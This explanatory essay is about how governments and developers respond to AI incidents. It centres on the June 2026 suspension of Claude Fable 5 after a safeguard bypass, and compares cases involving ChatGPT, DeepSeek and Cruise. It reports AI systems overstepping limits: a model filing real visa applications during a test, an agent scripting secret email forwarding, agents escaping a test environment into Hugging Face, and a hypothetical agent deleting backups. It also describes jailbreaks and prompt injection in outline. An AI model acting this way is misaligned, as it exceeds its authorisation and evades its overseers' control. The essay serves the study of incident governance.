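# Suspension or Graduated Response: How Institutions React to AI Incidents

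## What counts as an AI incident and what a response can be

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes or contributes to harm, or breaks a limit that someone set for it. The system may be a chatbot, a program that screens benefit claims, or an *agent*, which works through a task in many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. After an incident, the developer (the company that built the system) can repair it, close the accounts of people who misused it, switch off one of its functions, or withdraw it for all users. A government can ask for any of these steps, and in some cases order them.

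Withdrawal is the bluntest of these measures. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, an American AI company, to take its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline for all users three days after their release. The alternative is a *graduated response*, whose severity matches the incident and rises or falls as evidence comes in. The words "incident", "shutdown" and "pause" each cover several different things, so discussing which response institutions choose, and which they should choose, requires some care with these terms.

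### Does an incident need a victim?

Governments and researchers disagree about whether an event must do harm to count as an AI incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes events that nearly did harm, according to a comparison of current definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

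Legislators have mostly sided with the OECD. The EU's AI Act requires a company to report a "serious incident" only once harm has happened. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable ("frontier") models, goes further. It also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to evade their monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

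An episode that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 does not fit the harm-based definitions well. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was being tested on filling in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had stayed secure. Under the OECD's definition this is probably a hazard at most, even though the model repeatedly went beyond the exercise and into a live government process. A definition that also covers breaches of a model's limits would include such cases. It would also include many trivial events inside laboratories, so the label "incident" alone is a poor guide to how strong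 a response should be.

A *near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. For example, a hospital has a near-miss if its AI system proposes ten times the right dose of a drug and a pharmacist notices in time. It would be an incident if the patient took the drug and fell ill. Real cases are harder to classify. In November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and no email went out. That makes this a near-miss, though one could argue that an agent that writes such a script has already broken a limit. Sidhu and colleagues list the border between near-misses and incidents among the field's open problems.

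Near-misses matter when choosing a response because the harm done can be a poor measure of the danger. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested ten incidents against criteria for deciding which ones need international attention. One was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. They rated it on a *severity scale*, an agreed way to grade how bad an incident or flaw is. Theirs runs up to 5, "catastrophic". They rated the actual harm 2 or 3 and the harm an attacker could have done 4 or 5. Counting events one at a time can also mislead. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at the peak of one episode. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3 and all of them together 4 or 5, so a regulator who bases the response on a single image will do too little.

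### Control incidents and jailbreaks

A *control incident* is one in which an AI agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator set. The term comes from voluntary guidance that three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in October 2026. For example, a company might ask an agent to free up space in one shared folder. The agent finds little there that it can remove, so it deletes the backups on another server. Its account had technical permission to delete those files, but the task did not authorise it to do so. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an op-ed in Eurasia Review, draws this distinction throughout.

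According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If an outsider hides a command in a web page and an agent reading the page obeys it (a *prompt injection*), the agencies treat the act as instructed.

A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to get into a neighbour's wireless network may supply the steps when the user asks for them as dialogue in a play. Finding a jailbreak doesn't necessarily hurt anybody. A researcher who finds one in an authorised test and reports it has caused a near-miss at most. Jailbreaks also vary widely in reach. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.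 In that system, a jailbreak that works for one action or target scores zero for scope, and one that carries over to unrelated kinds of cyberattack scores three.

Jailbreaks and uninstructed acts can produce similar headlines, as Hoefer notes, but they call for different remedies. A jailbreak involves a person using a method, so the developer can close that person's account and train a filter to recognise the method while everyone else keeps using the model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, says that in conventional computer security, patching a system typically makes it less vulnerable in future. A filter against one jailbreak is a similar patch, though it may leave other methods open. Its urgency depends mainly on how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools and how easily other people will find it.

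When a model acts without instruction, there is no user account to close. The cause may be the model's own tendencies, the permissions the operator gave it or a faulty test set-up, and at first nobody knows which. Other copies of the model may be doing the same thing. The US agencies therefore ask operators to stop the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agent obtained, and restart only after checking that the containment works. Participants in a NIST workshop noted that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can act through several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The response to a control incident should therefore include an early stop, at least a local one, whereas a jailbreak can often be handled with a targeted fix, unless it opens every dangerous capability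 to anyone who tries it.

Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides, divided incidents into those where the AI system is the object of an attack and those where it is the subject, through misuse or malfunction. A jailbreak used to commit a crime seems to belong in both categories, since the user first attacks the safeguards and then misuses the model. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga criticised the agencies for leaving out acts that an adversary steered. This seems fair as a complaint about who needs help and warning, because a firm whose systems an agent has broken into hardly cares who steered it. The agencies' distinction between steered and unprompted acts is still useful as a guide to repair, because blocking an outsider's commands does not stop an agent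 that breaks rules unprompted.

### How responses differ

A *restriction* limits some users, functions, uses or volumes while the rest of the system keeps running. A *shutdown* stops the whole system for all users, temporarily or permanently. In a *suspension*, whoever imposes the stop intends to lift it once certain conditions are met, whether or not those conditions are written down. Responses vary along six dimensions, both within and between these categories.

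| Dimension | Mild end | Severe end |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | One account or customer | Every user |
| Which functions | One kind of request | The whole system |
| How long | Hours, with a stated end | Indefinitely |
| How easily undone | The developer changes a setting back | Deletion of the model |
| Who orders it | The developer, by its own choice | A government, by binding order |
| Which stage | A single test run | Training, testing, internal use and public release together |

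A measure can be severe in one respect and mild in all others. Since Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic has sorted cybersecurity requests into those it allows, monitors or blocks, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. This policy applies to every user worldwide, but only to cybersecurity requests. OpenAI paused some of its work on its Astra model after tests indicated that the model could reach a critical level of cyber capability, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. Such a pause can be a heavy burden on a developer without affecting the products customers already use.

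People are most likely to misjudge a measure's reversibility. Switching a model back on may take minutes, but a business that has moved its work to another supplier may not return. If a government ordered the stop, the developer cannot lift it alone, however quickly it fixes the fault. The harm that a measure is meant to prevent also varies in how reversible it is. Gomez and colleagues split the reversibility of harm into four layers: whether anyone can contain the damage, regain control, restore the technical state, and restore the state of society. A stop that the developer can lift the next day is easy to justify if it prevents an irreversible data leak, but an open-ended stop is much harder to justify for a flaw that has so far produced a few wrong answers.

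An institution can arrange its measures in a *response ladder*, a list fixed in advance and ordered by severity, with conditions for moving between measures. The stated condition that puts a measure into force is its *trigger*, and the one that lifts it is its *exit condition*. Public authorities may also face a legal requirement of *proportionality*, which means that a measure must be suitable for its aim, no more restrictive than necessary, and not excessive for what it achieves.

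### What makes a response "control-first"

A *control-first response* begins with suspension or a broad ban before anyone has tried narrower measures or ruled them out. A ban is broad if it shuts out a large share of users or prevents most of the system's intended uses. Ruling out a measure requires a reason that applies to the case, such as the developer being unable to tell attackers from other users. Someone can give that reason in advance in a response ladder, so a response that begins with a stop is not always control-first. The term is neutral, and a control-first response may turn out to be right. It is also distinct from "AI control", a technical research programme on keeping AI systems safe even if they work against their overseers.

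A developer that switches its chatbot off for two hours because of an alarming report its staff have not yet read closely is making a control-first response, since the definition does not depend on duration. A shutdown this short is about the least disruptive response of that kind. If the developer then brings the chatbot back with one function disabled, the response as a whole is also graduated, because "control-first" describes the first step and "graduated" describes the full response.

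Whether a response counts as a suspension or a restriction depends largely on what it stops. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers during an evaluation. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. This was a restriction on the models' use rather than a suspension, because it stopped only the institute's own test runs.

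A ban on one function, even a permanent one, is also a restriction. If a regulator forbids a general-purpose chatbot to edit photographs of real people but leaves its other functions alone, the response is not control-first. But if a product has only one function, such as a face-recognition service, banning that function shuts the product down.

When a developer withholds a release before launch, nobody loses a service they had, and companies often hold back unready products. Withholding a release falls under the term only if it responds to an incident and the decision-maker stops the whole launch without considering a partial one. OpenAI chose a partial launch after the Fable 5 order, staggering the release of its GPT-5.6 models instead of making them generally available, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*.

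The hardest response to classify is a narrow order that in practice cuts off every user. The June 2026 order barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, the Japanese trade publication @IT (2026) reports in *公開3日で停止した「Claude Fable 5」が復活 AI脱獄の採点ルールも稼働*. The order was written as a limit on one class of users but had the effect of a shutdown. Its effect seems the better basis for classifying it, because American customers lost the model as completely as foreign ones did. Otherwise an authority could avoid the "shutdown" label by drafting an order that nobody can carry out selectively. Whether the response was also control-first depends on what officials and the company had tried in the days before.

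### Being able to stop, stopping first, and pausing AI

Support for "shutdown" can mean support for any of three claims, the mildest being that a shutdown should be possible. The Eurasia Review op-ed on losing control proposes a standard for defence systems under which accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain actions outside a system's authorised scope, in the time the mission allows. In its hypothetical example, an operator withdraws a military logistics system's authority to redirect shipments and the main screen confirms the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service. An off-switch therefore needs testing across everything the system can reach. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US agencies' October 2026 guidance calls for shutdown policies to cover unintended activity and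 failed monitors.

The claim that a shutdown should come first concerns the order of measures. It assumes that someone can stop the system, but being able to stop a system doesn't mean that should be the first response. Trains have emergency brakes, but drivers slow down normally for most signals. Someone who prefers to begin with restrictions also has reason to want a working off-switch, since the restrictions may fail.

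A pause in AI development as a whole is a proposal about future systems across many companies. It doesn't need a particular incident to justify it, though incidents do add to support for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the months that followed, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for slower development, as The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* recounts. Someone who agrees with them can still think that one jailbreak deserves a patch and no suspension, and someone who rejects any general slowdown can still want a dangerous product off the market the same day.

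## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and took both offline that Friday night, after an order from the US Commerce Department. Selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July. The US government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*.

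### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for harmful cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin.

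Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Agencies inside the Commerce Department had also tested the model and approved it for launch, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report.

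Relations between Anthropic and the government were nonetheless poor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic had also added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that were to get an earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that this damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's warning may therefore have triggered the order without being its only cause.

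In launch week, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past the classifiers. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

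Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and both models were offline by about 10 pm. Some reports describe the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the order, but on the Anthropic source's timeline, that period ended nearly three hours before the order arrived.

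### Why an order about foreigners stopped the service for everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Under US export rules, the Commerce Department's export office can use such a letter to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, with no public rulemaking. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but never this broadly, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

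Anthropic now needed a licence before making either model available "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The Bloomberg report *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published by Business Standard, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was needed. The restriction was to last "until further notice", with no condition for lifting it.

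The phrase "wherever located" covered people inside the United States. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. Citizens and permanent residents are exempt, but an Indian engineer in California on a temporary work visa is not, and neither were Anthropic's foreign employees.

Asking users for their nationality at login would not have been enough to comply, because many businesses build the model into their own software, and a request from that software may come from any of their employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that they would have to control such indirect use as well. Serving only American customers would also have been unsafe, since American firms employ foreigners. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce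 Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that switching the models off for everyone may also have served a political purpose. That's possible, but with criminal penalties and no grace period, it is hard to see what else the company could safely have done that night.

### Doubts about the legal basis

Lawyers disagree about how weak the order was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework plausible on its face. He distinguishes three things Commerce might have been controlling.

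The first is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. These are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt. A control on them would apply only to the company's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers it needed for the repair. The second is the model's answers, since the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would justify blocking certain answers, but to justify a blanket ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. The third is access to the running model. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

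After Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found further problems with it. Lutnick had cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a fixed set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to all foreigners. The export office had also explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model by training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions (*distillation*). The essay answers that people can also reverse-engineer compiled software with effort, yet the deemed-export rule exempts it.

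Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". It may also raise a free-speech problem, since courts have treated published code as protected speech. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute sets for emerging technologies. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. None of this could help Anthropic on the Friday evening, when it had to comply immediately or risk prosecution.

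### Did Anthropic refuse a lesser step?

The administration's defence relies heavily on the report that Anthropic had already turned down a milder request. Its named source is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration and used to be its AI czar. On Saturday 13 June he wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reports that, by his account, Amodei refused and the administration then acted "reluctantly". Sacks said this was his belief after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is at least partly second-hand.

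Unnamed officials gave accounts that overlap with his. The one who described hours of talks to Axios mentioned efforts to get the model pulled but did not mention a fix. Nolan reports that others told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them. A source close to the company says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The accounts also conflict on whether Amodei was reachable. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, but the source denied that there was any retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

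Both sides agree that officials asked for the model to be taken down, that Amodei argued the bypass was narrow, and that the model stayed up until the letter arrived. They dispute whether a fix was ever a real option, but this may matter less than it seems. Security experts told the Financial Times that repairing this type of flaw takes weeks. Even if officials would have accepted a fix, the 90-minute deadline left withdrawal as the only practical option.

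Officials did try a request, which is milder than an order, but they requested the same full stop. None of these accounts includes a request for a restriction that would have left most of Fable 5 running. On this evidence the response was control-first, though records of the calls could change that conclusion. The House members asked Lutnick whether anyone had sought a voluntary pause, restriction or repair beforehand, and how long the developer had to act. Anthropic could also have offered a short pause. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that fixing the flaw or pausing access would have averted the whole affair.

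### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique had found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. In its later tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal at stake. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

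The government's supporters described something much worse. Sacks wrote of the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Semafor's unnamed sources said officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for this suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it with the company. The public evidence favours the narrower reading. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

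Officials had a better argument that did not depend on the details of Amazon's finding. One told Axios that rival models were a lesser threat because they fell below the level of Mythos. By that reasoning, if Fable 5's filters failed completely, an attacker would get Mythos, a more dangerous model than any rival's. A small hole in the filters might be a sign of a larger one. This worry is reasonable, but it applied just as much on 9 June, when the government let the launch go ahead and Anthropic said openly that people would find some jailbreaks.

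Many security professionals sided with the company. On Sunday 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer, led an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* reports that the letter had 54 signatories at first, and SC Media reports that it later had more than 100. The signatories agreed that the models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said other tools could do this too. They wanted the controls lifted and an open, scientific process for assessing such risks in future. Helen Toner, who directs a security think tank at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that an export control was a poor tool for the purpose because it cut off allied governments just when they should have been using the model for defence.

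Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen defended the order. Both had strongly opposed AI regulation until a few weeks before, and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, accused such defenders of intellectual dishonesty, according to Japan Today. Other observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself with years of warnings about models like these. Those warnings may explain why officials took the report seriously, but they are not evidence that this particular bypass was dangerous. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with the company, which made it harder to believe the administration's claim that the two disputes were unrelated.

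### Narrower measures open on 12 June

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why milder measures would not be enough. Readers have to use the rules, and what both sides did over the following weeks, to infer whether any were available.

| Measure | Legally available? | Technically available? |
|---|---|---|
| New filter against the technique, with Fable 5 still running | Yes, as a request | Yes, but in weeks |
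| Temporary block on all cybersecurity requests | Yes, as a request | Probably within days, since the classifiers existed; many harmless requests would fail |
| Watching for the technique and closing accounts that used it | Yes, as a request | Yes, since Anthropic kept Fable 5 data for 30 days; it would catch misuse only after the fact |
| Stopping Fable 5 but leaving Mythos 5 with vetted partners | Yes, an order can name one model | Yes, if the order exempted partners' foreign staff |
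| Licence requirement for listed hostile countries only | On firmer ground than the worldwide order, though remote access may not be an export | By location, yes; by nationality, no |
| The same order with a few days' notice, the evidence attached and an exit condition | Probably | Yes |

The treatment of Mythos 5 is the hardest part of the order to justify. The reported fault was in Fable 5's safeguards. Glasswing partners had deliberately been given Mythos 5, the less guarded model, so a way around Fable 5's filters gave them nothing new. Officials were worried about who was on the partner list, but a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off one telecommunications company when officials objected to it. Two weeks after the order, Commerce itself went back to a list of vetted partners.

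A temporary block on cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 looks like the best match for the danger officials described, although a jailbreak could get past a stricter filter too. A ban limited to hostile countries would have added little, since Anthropic already barred users in China.

The main difficulty with the first three measures is that the government could only ask for them. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing of new models but provided no way to stop a release. Just Security suggests that Commerce may have had only one-off private directives available. An official who thought that the bypass was serious and that Anthropic was dismissing it would have had one binding tool. Even so, the government could have limited it to one model, fewer people or a fixed period. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued that a functioning administration would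 simply have asked for more testing or more safeguards before the release.

### The terms of return and the costs

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks were at an impasse. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many experts say no developer can currently build. For a while, therefore, Anthropic could not meet the condition for lifting the order.

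Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for listed organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. He also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

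On 30 June he withdrew the 12 June controls completely. According to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported, Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included detecting and addressing security risks proactively. In its own, longer list of commitments, the company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, share information quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some of this continued existing cooperation, but most of it concerns future releases and has little to do with repairing the flaw that Amazon found.

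The fix was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It also wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for these errors, so outsiders can't weigh them against the 99%. 9to5Google's *Claude Fable 5 is making a dramatic return with 'extraordinarily strong' safeguards* joked that the restricted model might just be Opus 4.8 "in a mask". If Anthropic is right that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, then the classifier interrupts programmers' work while preventing very little harm.

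Users were without Fable 5 for more than eighteen days. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, which must have reduced the disruption, but businesses whose software called Fable 5 directly still had to find and reroute those calls. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer than American ones. The political effects may last longest. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that others can unplug any infrastructure they control, and politicians elsewhere in Europe renewed their calls for AI that Washington cannot switch off.

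### The limit on GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the administration handled OpenAI's next model differently. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The officials were still building their framework for testing new models. They also wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could get the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

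OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. DW reports that OpenAI objected to the arrangement as a long-term default. It released the model generally on 9 July. The limit was not a response to an incident, so it was not control-first. It shows that officials could arrange access for a short list of trusted users within days when a developer cooperated, though this was easier because nobody yet depended on the model.

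Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its limit as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's order, but that description is open to doubt. The day after the Fable 5 order, a person familiar with the matter called it a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who rejected that reading in July, saying that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and noting that the 2 June executive order bars mandatory licensing. But a week earlier, when Lutnick announced Fable 5's return, he said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

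## How regulators have responded to other AI incidents

According to published accounts, the Fable 5 order began with a complete halt. If regulators generally work this way, other well-documented incidents should show the same sequence. This section compares cases from 2023 to October 2026, mainly by what the authority did first and how long it waited before doing more. A letter with questions counts as a first measure even if a block follows within the week, but it should count for less if the authority didn't really intend to wait for the answers.

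### Italy stops ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 20 March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some payment details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active at the time. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority's president issued the order alone, under an urgency procedure.

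The leak prompted the order, but most of the grounds concerned ChatGPT's normal operation. In the Garante's view, OpenAI had not told people what it did with their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. The chatbot made false statements about real people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms set a minimum of 13. None of this was new at the end of March, so it is hard to see why the Garante could not have set a deadline first.

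The Garante's order concerned data rather than access, but OpenAI could not run a chatbot in Italy without processing what users there typed, so it blocked access to ChatGPT across the country. As with Fable 5, the effect was a shutdown, but only in Italy. The order was also control-first, since the Garante had taken no earlier step against ChatGPT.

After a video call with OpenAI's executives, the Garante published a list of conditions on 12 April, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, 29 days after the order. It had added a fuller privacy notice, a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training, a way to request the deletion of false statements, and a screen asking users to confirm their age. A child could click through the age screen, and the Garante asked for a proper age-verification plan later.

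In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same problems and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned. According to press reports, a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The suspension led to product changes in four weeks, while the slower, more formal process had produced no lasting penalty after three years. This is an argument for suspending early, though a threat to suspend in four weeks' time might have worked as well.

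Other European data-protection authorities had the same facts and let ChatGPT keep operating. Spain's opened an inquiry in April 2023, and the EU's authorities set up a joint task force. Italy's authority, the Garante, seems to have been unusually willing to order suspensions. In February 2023, before its order against ChatGPT, it issued a similar one against Replika, a companion chatbot, over risks to children and emotionally fragile users.

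The Garante used the power again in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had just become one of the most downloaded apps in the world. This time it first asked DeepSeek, on 28 January, what personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China, and gave it 20 days to reply. DeepSeek answered almost at once that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

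I would not call this response control-first in the way the ChatGPT order was. Two days is a short time for a lesser measure to work, but a company that denies the regulator's authority gives it good reason to expect further requests to fail.

 

Italy's order against DeepSeek had little visible effect. The app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before, and the regulator did not follow up within weeks with a list of conditions for its return, as it had for OpenAI. South Korea's privacy regulator achieved more with a milder measure. In February 2025 it persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads while existing users kept their access, and downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy. Italy's competition authority also opened a case against DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that the chatbot makes things up. It closed the case around the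 turn of 2026 in return for better warnings, without suspending the service.

### California halves the Cruise fleet, then suspends it

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran up to about 300 driverless cars at night in San Francisco in the summer of 2023. On 10 August a state commission allowed the company to charge for rides at any hour. A week later one of its cars, with a passenger inside, collided with a fire engine on an emergency call.

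The next day California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night, while the DMV investigated. Cruise agreed. The limit reduced the number of possible accidents, and the DMV did not need to know what had gone wrong before requesting it.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public, with immediate effect.

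The DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had shown it footage of the impact but not of the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise disputed this at the time, but in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with the federal road-safety regulator. The DMV's second reason may matter more to the choice between a suspension and a fleet cap. A cap works only if the regulator can trust what the company reports about the cars still on the road, and by late October the DMV no longer trusted Cruise's reports.

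Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide two days after the suspension. It then recalled 950 of them to change the software that had made the car pull over after the collision. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to regain its permits but set no date. Cruise had not recovered them by December 2024, when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

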